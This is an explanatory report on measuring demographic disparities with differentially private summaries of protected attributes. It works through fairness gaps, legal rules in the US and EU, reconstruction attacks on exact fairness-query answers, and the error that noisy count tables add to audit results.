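# Auditing for Disparities with Differentially Private Sketches of Protected Attributes

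## Why audit with an attribute the auditor may not see?

A fairness audit checks whether a decision procedure, such as a lender's scoring model or an employer's screening tool, gives different results to different groups of people. It groups people by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which an institution may not base unfair treatment. The audit mostly subtracts one group's rate, such as its loan approval rate, from another's. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the people who run audits often lack that information. Sometimes nobody collected it, or the law or a company's own rules keep it in another department.

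One way around the problem is for whoever holds the protected attribute to publish a deliberately noisy summary of it. The noise must be large enough to hide any one person's group but small enough to leave differences between groups visible. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, provides a rule for how much noise is enough. NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it, though it still lacks common standards.

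### What an audit measures

Take an invented lender with 10,000 applicants, 8,000 of them in group A and 2,000 in group B. The lender accepts 4,000 people from A and 900 from B. The acceptance rates are 50% and 45%, and the difference between them is the demographic parity gap:

4,000/8,000 − 900/2,000 = 0.50 − 0.45 = 5 percentage points

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) calls the same quantity the "statistical parity gap". Its definition also covers models that output a probability of acceptance, for which one averages the probabilities in each group instead of counting acceptances.

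A lender might object that the groups differ in how many of their members would repay. The equal opportunity gap accounts for this by making the same subtraction only among people whose true outcome was favourable, here those who would repay. Suppose 5,000 people in A and 1,000 in B would repay, and the lender accepts 3,500 and 700 of them. Both rates are 70%, so the equal opportunity gap is zero, while the demographic parity gap is still 5 points. Which figure matters depends on what you think the lender owes its applicants. The equal opportunity gap is also harder to measure, because a lender rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

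*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of disparity that covers both measures, as well as differences in accuracy and in false positive rates. Each disparity is the difference between two groups' averages of some function of the decision and the true outcome, taken over a chosen set of people. An auditor without group labels can't compute these averages because they require knowing who belongs to each group.

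In the example, an auditor with no labels would see only that 4,900 of 10,000 people were accepted, an overall rate of 49%. Even knowing the sizes of the two groups, the auditor couldn't tell which group is worse off. If all 2,000 people in B were accepted, A's rate would be 36.25% and B's would be 100%. If none were, A's rate would be 61.25% and B's would be zero. So the gap could be anything from 61 points in A's favour to 64 points in B's. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) addresses this situation, where outcomes are in one dataset and protected attributes in another. It gives a method for finding every joint distribution that the separate datasets allow, and the fairness figures that go with them. Extra data can narrow the range.

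Full labels would still leave some uncertainty. If the 10,000 applicants are a sample of the people the lender will go on to judge, the gap has a standard error of

√(0.50 × 0.50/8,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/2,000) ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.25 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 2.6 to 7.4 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from B, because B is small. Any noise that protects privacy comes on top of this.

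*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) gives evidence that an auditor can often choose a remedy for bias with incomplete protected labels, but not that one can measure a disparity without them. Tomar ran audits on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Each audit compared several methods for reducing bias and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the protected labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. (The reruns also drew different rows of data, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable.) The experiment doesn't test measurement without labels, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the full set to score those methods. Tomar is explicit that an audit with missing labels can't show who benefited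 or who was harmed.

### How the attribute goes missing

US law bars the use of race in developing or running consumer credit models, as Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) note in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. A model can still treat groups unequally without using the protected attribute, because other features can carry information about it and act as proxies. Hamman and colleagues mention the Apple Card, which critics accused of giving women lower credit limits than equally qualified men, although the model had not been trained on gender.

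Institutions often respond by splitting the work. According to Hamman and colleagues, a compliance team holds the entire dataset, including protected attributes, and decides which columns the model developers may see. The developers train their models without the protected columns. Before deployment, they can ask the compliance team for a model's fairness figures and use them to decide whether to keep the model. However, exact figures can reveal which groups individuals belong to, which weakens the separation.

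Legal pressure on US lenders to check for disparities eased in 2026. The notice heading *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, describes a final rule of 22 April that removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group. A demographic parity gap is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would bring to a disparate-impact case. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, says the Bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years of the Act, and gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and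 a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October; Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. For now, a US lender has less to fear under this Act from an unmeasured gap than it had when Hamman and colleagues wrote, though it may still want to measure the gap, and other laws may still require it to.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on applications for small-business credit, including the owners' race and sex. Under the latest CFPB rule, lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, so the data gap that the Act was meant to close will have lasted more than seventeen years after it passed.

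Outside lending, the usual obstacle is that no one has collected the attribute. Elzayn and colleagues observe that companies and government agencies rarely hold individual-level data on race. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't collect taxpayers' race, even though executive orders in force at the time of their paper required agencies to assess disparities in their programmes.

Asking people to volunteer the information only partly solves the problem. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members. Those members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the rest. The team's statistical correction identified the direction of the resulting bias but could not determine its size. Companies without enough self-reported data often estimate race from names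 and addresses, which introduces other errors.

Tomar adds that records can be inconsistent and that the share of missing labels can differ between groups. When it does, an audit of only the people with labels could show a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Researchers have proposed that trusted third parties collect protected attributes on everyone's behalf, but *Beyond Internal Data* notes that such data remains difficult to get in practice.

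### The European rule

In the European Union, the main limit is data-protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health, only on one of a short list of legal grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so the GDPR restricts an audit by ethnicity much more than an audit by sex.

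Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, supplied a ground for bias testing only to providers of high-risk systems, the firms that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The new article keeps the permission for those providers and extends it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The recital that explains the change uses the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep certain groups from public services.

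The permission remains narrow. During negotiations, the Union's data-protection authorities asked that such processing stay strictly necessary and closely limited, as the National Law Review reported. The negotiators agreed and reinstated the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4a lets an organisation use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and the organisation must record why. It also requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, tight access control, and deletion once the organisation has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Most important for an outside auditor, the data may not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".

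A noisy summary fits that condition rather well, because the holder keeps the raw attribute and shares only the summary. The summary itself may still count as special-category data, and Article 4a does not mention differential privacy. A lawyer would probably want to know how much the summary reveals about each person, which differential privacy can at least quantify.

The new permission lets European organisations test for bias by ethnicity, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that extending it to systems outside the high-risk class creates no duty to look for bias. Under the new dates Orrick gives, providers of high-risk systems will have that duty from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

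### What differential privacy promises

When one party holds an attribute that another needs, they can use encryption to compute with it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this is the wrong guarantee because it does not limit what the result itself reveals. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier whose finished form contains some of its training records. If race is one of the columns, the published model discloses the race of the people in those records, even if the parties encrypted every step of the training.

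Differential privacy limits what the output can reveal. Call the column of protected attributes G and everything else in the dataset R, including the lender's decisions. Two columns G and G′ are neighbours if they differ in exactly one person's entry: everyone has the same group in both, except that one applicant is in A in the first and in B in the second. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private in the protected attribute if, for every R, every pair of neighbours G and G′, and every set O of possible outputs,

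Pr[M(R, G) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(R, G′) ∈ O] + δ

Switching one person's group barely changes the probability of any output the holder might publish, so a reader of that output can't tell with any confidence which of the two columns it came from.

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. Smaller values protect privacy better but need more noise. For example, suppose a snoop knows the group of every applicant but one, and thinks that applicant has a 20% chance of being in B. If δ is zero, a release with ε = 0.1 can move that estimate only to between 18% and 22%, while a release with ε = 1 can move it to between 8% and 40%.

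Delta (δ) allows a small exception to the rule. A holder who picks one of the 10,000 applicants at random and publishes that person's true group satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. This is why sensible values of δ are far below one over the number of people.

The more common form of differential privacy covers a person's whole record. Neighbouring datasets then differ by the addition or removal of one applicant or, in a close variant, by the replacement of one applicant's entire entry. This version also protects the fact that someone applied and whether the lender accepted them. The attribute-only version, which Jagielski and colleagues make their main goal, protects neither, so in the example the holder could publish the exact count of 4,900 acceptances. This is usually acceptable for an audit inside a lender, because the developers already know who applied and what the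 decision was, but it may not be for a public release.

The same epsilon also means different things in the add-or-remove and change-of-group versions. In a table that counts accepted and refused applicants in groups A and B, adding one applicant changes one of the four cells by one, while moving an applicant from A to B changes two cells. A procedure that satisfies the add-or-remove version with budget ε guarantees only 2ε against a change of group, because that change amounts to one removal and one addition. A claim of "epsilon equals one" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) partly to help organisations judge such claims.

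Differential privacy prevents anyone from learning much more about a person than they could have learned had that person declined to state a race. Someone may still be able to guess the person's group, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge. If postcode and race line up perfectly in some city, a private release may reveal that pattern, and a company that knows its customers' postcodes can then infer their race.

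### How much noise, and what it costs

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the quantity the holder wants to release. Group B has 900 accepted applicants, and switching one person's group changes that count by at most one, so its sensitivity is 1. When the holder releases several numbers at once, sensitivity is usually the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in all of them.

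The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a tail on each side. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the count of 900 with ε = 1, the scale is 1, and the published figure lies within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, it lies within 30 equally often. In a group of 2,000, an error of 3 people shifts the acceptance rate by 0.15 of a percentage point, which is negligible beside a sampling error of 1.25 points, but an error of 30 shifts it by 1.5 points.

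The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution and needs a δ above zero. For ε below 1, a standard recipe sets the standard deviation to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to the count of 900 would have a standard deviation of almost 10, compared with less than 3 under Laplace. The Gaussian mechanism is therefore worse for a single count, but it is useful when one person affects many numbers, because it measures sensitivity by the square root of the sum of squared changes. If one person can change 100 counts by one each, the sensitivity is 100 for Laplace but only 10 for Gaussian, and the Gaussian noise is about a third as large.

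Under the basic rule of composition, privacy losses add up, so two releases about the same applicants with ε = 0.5 each have a total privacy loss of 1.0, and ten have a total of 5. More refined theorems give a total that grows more slowly over many releases, but they require a positive δ. Jagielski and colleagues use one of these theorems for an algorithm that consults the protected attribute repeatedly during training. The privacy budget for each round then shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, rather than with the number itself as it would under simple addition.

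Post-processing, by contrast, adds no privacy loss. Once the holder has released noisy counts, an auditor can subtract them, divide them, round a negative count up to zero or use them in a further calculation without revealing anything more about anyone, as long as the auditor does not go back to the raw attribute. Together the two rules make a strong case for publishing one good summary and letting people compute from it, because answering each new question from the raw data adds to the privacy loss.

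### Who adds the noise

The setup so far is the central model, in which the party adding the noise sees everyone's true group. The people in the data have to trust that party, but the noise can be small because a single random draw protects a whole count.

In the local model, each person's value gets its own noise before anyone combines it with the rest. The classic method is randomised response, which replaces each true value with a random one at a known rate. With two groups and ε = 1, each person's label has a 27% chance of flipping. An analyst who knows this rate can correct for the flips on average, but the resulting estimates are much less precise. In the example, the estimated size of group B would have a standard deviation of about 96 people, compared with 1.4 in the central model at the same ε.

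Osoba and colleagues still chose local noise for LinkedIn's self-reported race data. They prefer to protect each record before it enters any computation, and contrast this with Meta's system for measuring disparities in advertising, which adds noise to the aggregated output. The term "local" can be slightly misleading here, because the LinkedIn team that holds the survey answers does the randomising, so members still have to trust that team with their original answers. In the strictest form, people randomise their answers on their own devices, and no company sees the originals.

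### The sketch and the three parties

Here, a private sketch is any summary of the protected attribute with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. Computer scientists usually use "sketch" to mean a compressed summary of data, but a private sketch need not be compressed. It can be four noisy counts, or a list of 10,000 randomised labels that is no shorter than the original.

The audits described here involve three roles. The attribute holder is the server, team or institution that has the protected attribute and releases the sketch. The auditor is whoever uses the sketch to test for disparities, inside or outside the organisation. The holders of other features have the decisions, the model's scores, or data such as income and postcode. One party can fill two of these roles. In the lending arrangement of Hamman and colleagues, the compliance team is the attribute holder, while the model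 developers hold the other features and also, in effect, do the auditing. Jagielski and colleagues consider a regulator that holds the protected attribute and a company that holds the rest.

Someone has to link applicants' protected attributes to the lender's decisions, because a noisy count of people in group B doesn't show how many of them the lender accepted. The decisions can go to the attribute holder, who counts acceptances in each group and adds noise to the counts. Or the attribute holder can release a randomised label for each applicant, which the auditor matches to the lender's decisions.

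## Can exact answers to fairness questions reveal who belongs to which group?

When a lender's developers ask the compliance team for a model's demographic parity gap, the simplest reply is the exact figure. Hamman and colleagues show that such replies can reveal applicants' groups, even though each gap averages over thousands of people. Developers who choose their models carefully can learn any one applicant's group from one or two answers, and everyone's group from enough of them.

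### From one applicant to all of them

Suppose the developers submit a model that accepts one applicant and rejects the other 9,999. If that applicant is in group A, A's acceptance rate is 1/8,000 and B's is zero, so the gap is +0.0125 percentage points. If the applicant is in B, the gap is −0.05 percentage points. The gap therefore reveals the applicant's group through its sign and the size of that group through its magnitude.

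A compliance team would probably notice a model that refuses almost everybody, but two ordinary models can reveal an applicant's group just as well. One is the lender's real model, with its gap of 5 points, and the other is a copy that differs only in accepting one applicant whom the original refused. The copy's gap is 5.0125 points if that applicant is in A and 4.95 points if the applicant is in B. The two models are almost equally accurate, and neither looks odd on its own.

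To get everyone's group, the developers can treat the gap as a weighted sum. Give each applicant j an unknown weight v_j, which is 1/8,000 for a member of A and −1/2,000 for a member of B. Let h_ij be 1 if model i accepts applicant j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

gap of model i = h_i1 × v_1 + h_i2 × v_2 + … + h_i10,000 × v_10,000

The developers know all the h's because they built the models, and the compliance team tells them the gap, so each model gives them one equation in 10,000 unknowns. If they have 10,000 models and no model's decisions are a weighted sum of the others', they can solve for every v and learn every applicant's group. They can create these models from one good model by making 10,000 copies and flipping a different applicant's decision in each.

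Applicants are only slightly better protected if the compliance team reports the size of the gap but not its direction. Someone can still sort them into two groups with the same number of queries. The answers don't show which group is which, but anyone who knows that B is the smaller group can tell. Queries about the equal opportunity gap can reveal group membership only for people whose true outcome was favourable, because the calculation excludes everyone else.

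### Why a small minority is easier to expose

Hamman and colleagues use compressed sensing to bring the number of queries below ten thousand. This technique recovers a list of numbers from fewer equations than unknowns when most of the numbers are zero. Subtracting each applicant's weight from 1/8,000 gives zero for everyone in A and 1/8,000 + 1/2,000 for everyone in B. Many lists will fit the answers, and the usual method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest total, which tends to be a list with few non-zero entries. If the smaller group has N0 members out of n people, the number of queries needed is of the order of N0 log(n/N0).

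When one group is much smaller than the other, it takes fewer answers to work out who belongs to it. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people out of 100, so it takes about 44 yes-or-no answers to single out the right 10. If each of the 100 could be in either group, it would take 100 answers. The saving shrinks as the groups become closer in size.

The experiment used the Adult dataset, a public set of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The protected attribute was race, limited to White and Black, and 10.4% of the people were Black. Hamman and colleagues trained a base model without race, then made the other models by randomly shifting each predicted probability by up to 0.1 in either direction. The models had a mean accuracy of 86.23% and barely differed from one another. On a test set of 100 people, exact gaps for 40 models revealed everyone's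 race. With 25 models, the attack's accuracy averaged over the two races was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With 1,000 people, 400 models were enough. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, 310 of them women, the attack needed 800 models to recover everyone's sex. If similar proportions held for the lender, where B makes up 20% of applicants, exposing everyone's group would take several thousand queries. An automated training run can produce that many models, but a compliance team can limit how many it answers for. The two-model attack on one person is harder to stop this way, because the limit would have to be one audit.

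An attacker can also start by guessing each person's group from their other features. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) describes a method that then makes the smallest changes needed for the guesses to match what the attacker knows about the model's fairness. These changes significantly improved the guesses.

### Why small errors don't prevent it

Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point hides the difference between the two nearly identical models above, because both then have a gap of 5. But rounding fails against many queries. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a theorem about subset questions, which ask how many people in a chosen subset have a secret trait. Sufficiently accurate answers to enough of these questions reveal the trait for almost everyone.

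A fairness query is a subset question. The subset is the people whom the model accepts, and the secret trait is membership of B. Anyone who knows the group sizes and the number of acceptances can turn the gap into a count:

members of B accepted = (4,900/8,000 − 0.05) ÷ (1/8,000 + 1/2,000) = 900

The developers choose the subset by choosing the model. They don't need to be able to ask about people by name. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) stress in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that the attack only needs questions that select people by features the attacker already knows, and a model selects people by such features.

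Dinur and Nissim gave two attacks. In the first, the attacker asks how many members of A are in each possible subset of the n people, and each answer is wrong by at most E. The attacker then picks any assignment of people to groups whose counts are all within E of the answers. This assignment is wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, it would place either more than 2E members of B in A or more than 2E members of A in B. The attacker has asked about exactly those misplaced people, because it asked about every subset. For that subset, the true count and the assignment's count would differ by more than 2E, which is impossible because both are within E of the answer.

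Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with errors of 5%, which let the attacker get at least 80% of people right. In the lender example, that guarantee is no better than guessing that everyone is in A, which is also right for 80% of applicants. With errors of 1%, or 100 people, the attacker would be wrong about at most 400 applicants, whereas guessing would be wrong about 2,000.

The second attack matters more in practice because nobody can ask the 2^10,000 questions the first requires. It uses a number of random subsets roughly proportional to n. The attacker represents each person's membership in B as a fraction between 0 and 1, finds fractions that fit the answers using linear programming, a fast standard method, and then rounds each to 0 or 1. This attack needs more accurate answers than the first. If an assignment is wrong about d people, its count on a random subset typically differs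 from the truth by about √d or more. Answers accurate to within E people therefore rule out assignments that are wrong about many more than E² people. The attack works as long as E is well below √n, which is 100 people for the lender.

Changing the number of accepted members of B by one, with total acceptances unchanged, moves the gap by 0.0625 of a point. Rounding the gap to the nearest whole point therefore hides at most 8 people. The attacker would end up wrong about some constant multiple of 64 applicants out of 10,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so this is only a guide, but 8 is far below 100. An error of 100 people would shift the gap by 6.25 points, more than the gap the lender wants to measure.

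Errors that large still wouldn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who answers every question from a random half of the dataset. The attacker can't reconstruct the half the holder left out, but the answers may reveal everything about the other half.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is more sceptical. It correctly points out that Dinur and Nissim assumed a strict upper limit on errors, and that their theory doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The first point matters less than it seems to, because later researchers extended the efficient attack to cases where only three quarters of the answers are accurate. The second makes it useful to look at real cases, because whether an attack succeeds depends on which questions get answered.

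*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack of this kind on Diffix, a commercial database system designed to protect the privacy of the people in it. In simulations with noisy answers about 100 people, the attack's mean accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. Because of the noise, the attack needed many more answers than the 40 exact ones used on the Adult data, but it still worked.

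The largest demonstration involved race. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables that the Census Bureau had published. From published data alone, they could verify that they had perfectly reconstructed every record in 70% of census blocks, which covered 97 million people. In blocks like these, 3.4 million people differed in race and ethnicity from the most common combination on their block, and the attack inferred their actual census answers with 95% accuracy. Guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of these people, which counters critics' claim that such attacks do no better than guessing. A compliance team that answers a few dozen queries reveals far less than the Bureau, which had published more than 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 for every person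 counted.

### Noise scaled to the data at hand

Hamman and colleagues propose that the compliance team add enough noise to each gap to make the answers differentially private with respect to the protected attribute. However, the usual way of choosing the amount of noise adds far too much.

That method uses global sensitivity, which is the sensitivity in the worst possible dataset. For a gap, the worst dataset is one in which B has two members, one accepted and one refused. Moving the refused member to A raises B's acceptance rate from 50% to 100%. A's rate can also change slightly, so the gap can shift by 1/2 + 1/(n − 1). For m queries, the total sensitivity is m times as large, or about m/2. Laplace noise for a single query with ε = 1 would have a scale of about 50 percentage points, even though the lender's group B has 2,000 members rather than the two in the worst case.

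In the lender's actual data, switching one person's group moves the gap by at most 1/8,001 + 1/2,000, or about 0.06 of a percentage point. This figure, called the local sensitivity, depends on who is in which group, so scaling the noise to it could leak information. For example, very noisy answers would suggest that one group is tiny.

Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007, is a compromise between the two. The attribute holder considers every possible assignment of people to groups and discounts its local sensitivity according to how many people would have to switch groups to get there:

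S(G) = the maximum over all G′ of [local sensitivity of G′ × e^(−β × d(G, G′))]

Here G is the true column of protected attributes, d is the number of people whose groups differ between G and G′, and β sets how fast the discount grows with d. Switching one person's group changes S by a factor of at most e^β, so the noise level reveals little about any one person's group.

For m gap queries about a smaller group of N0 people and a larger group of N1, Hamman and colleagues set β to ε/(6m) and find that

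S = the larger of m/(N1 + 1) + m/N0 and e^(−ε(N0 − 2)/(6m)) × (m/(n − 1) + m/2)

The first expression is the local sensitivity of the real data. The second is the two-member worst case, reduced to account for the N0 − 2 people who would have to leave the smaller group first. The compliance team takes a random draw from the Cauchy distribution, which has a central peak and very heavy tails, multiplies it by 6S/ε, and adds the result to each gap. Hamman and colleagues call this method Attribute-Conceal.

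For the lender, with a total privacy budget of ε = 1 for all the answers together, the formulas give these median errors in percentage points:

| Number of queries | Attribute-Conceal | Laplace noise, global sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 35 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 347 |
| 40 | 15 | 1,390 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 3,470 |

A true gap can't exceed 100 points in either direction, so the three- and four-digit errors make the answer worthless. For one query, Attribute-Conceal gives a fairly good answer instead. The heavy tails are a drawback, since one answer in twenty would be off by more than 4.8 points, nearly the whole gap. Hamman and colleagues offer a second version with Laplace noise and a small δ. With ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001, its error for a single query would stay within about 0.4 points 95% of the time.

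At ten queries, the typical error is about as large as the gap. It rises sharply between 40 and 100 queries, because each query gets so little of the privacy budget that the noise has to be calibrated to almost the worst case. For m queries, Attribute-Conceal uses a smaller noise scale than the Laplace method only if the smaller group has more than roughly 11m/ε members. For the lender at ε = 1, that advantage ends at about 186 queries.

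This condition casts doubt on the paper's own comparison. On the Adult data with 100 people, 25 queries and ε = 5, Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.011 for Attribute-Conceal and 0.201 for Laplace noise. By the rule above, the minority would need about 55 members for Attribute-Conceal to outperform Laplace, but a test set of 100 people has about 10. The formulas as printed give noise scales of roughly 12 for Attribute-Conceal and 2.6 for Laplace, so Attribute-Conceal should have done worse, and both errors should have been far larger than reported. The case for the method therefore rests on the mathematics, which favours it when groups are large and queries are few.

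The privacy budgets in the Adult comparison are also large, running from 5 to 100. Under ε = 5, someone who thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of being in B could become as much as 97% sure. At ε = 100 the guarantee gives almost no protection, and with 40 queries the attack scored 67% against Attribute-Conceal. At the smaller budgets it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, but this shows only that one attack failed.

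### Many queries or one release

The reported error also grows with the number of queries. At ε = 5 with 100 people, it rises from 0.011 for 25 queries to 0.078 for 40. A lender that tests hundreds of candidate models would soon lose either accuracy or privacy.

Limiting the number of queries is a crude remedy because some queries reveal much more than others. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker gains from repeated answers when the total privacy budget is fixed. Repeating a question gives the attacker only another noisy copy of the same equation. Under basic composition, this even leaves the attacker worse off, because the variance of the noise on each copy grows faster than the square of the number of copies, while averaging them reduces it only in proportion to that number. Questions about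 different subsets are more dangerous because they can separate one person from the rest. The analysis covers smoothly varying quantities such as averages of measurements, so it doesn't apply directly to counts of people in groups, but the difference between repeated and varied questions also matters in the fairness attack. That attack exposed 100 people by using forty slightly different models, and forty exact answers about one model would have exposed no more than a single answer.

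The alternative is to use the privacy budget on one release that the auditor can reuse freely. The reconstruction limit is also less of an obstacle with this approach. Cohen and colleagues note that histograms, in which each person falls into exactly one cell, can be differentially private with errors well below √n.

*Access Denied* (2025) finds that auditors can accurately compute gaps between groups from differentially private confusion matrices, which are tables of decisions against true outcomes, and considers these tables suitable for public release. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes an audit without rounds of queries and criticises earlier methods for protecting the auditor's questions instead of the audited organisation's data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that attackers could combine published audit results with outside datasets,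 and proposes that auditors work on synthetic records instead of real ones. A table of one model's decisions is the simplest of these releases, but auditors can't use it to assess the next model the lender trains.

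## How does a noisy table of group counts let others measure a gap?

The simplest private sketch is a table that counts how many people in each group received each decision. An auditor can compute a demographic parity gap from this table alone. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's system for detecting fraud in childcare allowances. *Access Denied* recounts that the institute had only tables of the system's past decisions by gender. It could not query the model or see its inputs, yet its figures later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Noise is added to such tables only to protect the people counted, and it reduces accuracy very little for groups as large as the lender's.

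### Building the table

The lender's developers send the attribute holder a list of applicants with the model's decision for each. The holder looks up everyone's group, counts the people in each of the four cells, adds a separate random number from the Laplace distribution to each count, and publishes the results. With ε = 1, one possible outcome is:

| Cell | True count | Noise | Published count |
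|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 4,000 | +1.7 | 4,001.7 |
| A, refused | 4,000 | −2.6 | 3,997.4 |
| B, accepted | 900 | −1.1 | 898.9 |
| B, refused | 1,100 | +3.2 | 1,103.2 |

The auditor treats the published counts as if they were the real ones:

4,001.7/(4,001.7 + 3,997.4) − 898.9/(898.9 + 1,103.2) ≈ 0.5003 − 0.4490 = 5.13 percentage points

The true gap is 5 points. The division is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. The auditor can also work out each group's size and acceptance rate.

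Changing one person's group lowers one cell's count by one and raises another's by one, so the sensitivity is 2 and the Laplace noise has a scale of 2/ε. A larger table needs no more noise per cell, because each person is counted in exactly one cell. Harvard University's *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025), a set of lecture slides, states this as a general theorem about histograms.

### How the noise reaches the gap

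Take one group with N members and a true acceptance rate of p. Call the noise in its accepted cell L₁ and the noise in its refused cell L₂. The auditor computes (pN + L₁)/(N + L₁ + L₂). When the noise is small compared with N, this differs from p by about

[(1 − p) × L₁ − p × L₂]/N

Laplace noise of scale b has a variance of 2b², which is 8 for each cell at ε = 1. The error in each group's rate therefore has a variance of 8 × [(1 − p)² + p²]/N², which gives a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points for A and 0.10 for B. The error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.10 points, nearly all of it from B.

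Sampling error in the same gap is 1.25 points. Independent errors combine through their squares:

√(1.245² + 0.104²) ≈ 1.249

So the noise increases the total standard error by about a third of one percent, and the 5-point gap is still four standard errors from zero.

The error from noise is inversely proportional to the size of the group, while sampling error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that size, so noise mainly affects audits of small groups. Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, similarly conclude that privacy noise seriously distorts the ratio of two groups' rates mostly when sampling error has already made that ratio unreliable.

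The auditor should still include the noise in the confidence interval. In one of Shoham and Ligett's simulations, with 200 people in each group, rates of 50% and ε = 1, intervals that ignored the noise contained the true ratio 93.3% of the time instead of 95%. Adding the noise variance fixes this. With groups of 150 and ε = 1, the corrected intervals were about 20% wider than those from exact counts. For the lender, they would be less than 1% wider.

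Simulated audits in *Access Denied* support the arithmetic. One used 7,750 people from a US dataset on reoffending, and nearly all the gaps computed from noisy tables with ε = 0.5 fell inside the 95% interval from the exact data. That audit used noise with a scale of 1/ε, so its ε = 0.5 corresponds to ε = 1 under the change-of-group standard used in this report.

### When the auditor already knows the decisions

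The lender's developers know that the model accepted 4,900 people and refused 5,100. If the guarantee covers only the protected attribute, the holder can publish just the two counts for B, and the developers can get A's by subtraction. Switching one applicant's group then changes only one published count, by one. This reduces the sensitivity to 1, the noise scale to 1/ε, and the error in the gap from 0.10 points to 0.06.

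An auditor who has all four noisy cells can remove some, but not all, of the extra noise. In the table above, the two accepted cells add up to 4,900.6, but the auditor knows the total should be 4,900 and can subtract 0.3 from each. Correcting the refused cells to their known total as well reduces the typical error to 0.09 points.

The saving applies only when there are two groups. With a third group, C, the holder would have to publish counts for both B and C, and moving someone from B to C would change both counts, which brings the noise scale back to 2/ε. The holder also can't publish exact group sizes to help the auditor. The size of B depends on the protected attribute, unlike the decisions, so publishing exactly 2,000 would break the privacy guarantee.

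### Why noisy counts beat a noisy gap

Hamman and colleagues add noise to the finished gap instead. For one model at ε = 1, the errors compare as follows, in percentage points:

| What gets the noise | Noise | Median error | 95% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap, using global sensitivity | Laplace, scale 50 points | 35 | 150 |
| The gap, using smooth sensitivity | Cauchy, scale 0.37 points | 0.37 | 4.8 |
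| Four counts | Laplace, scale 2 people | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Two counts, with decision totals known | Laplace, scale 1 person | 0.04 | 0.13 |

In the units of the gap itself, which runs from −1 to 1, the scales for the noisy gap are about 0.5 and 0.004.

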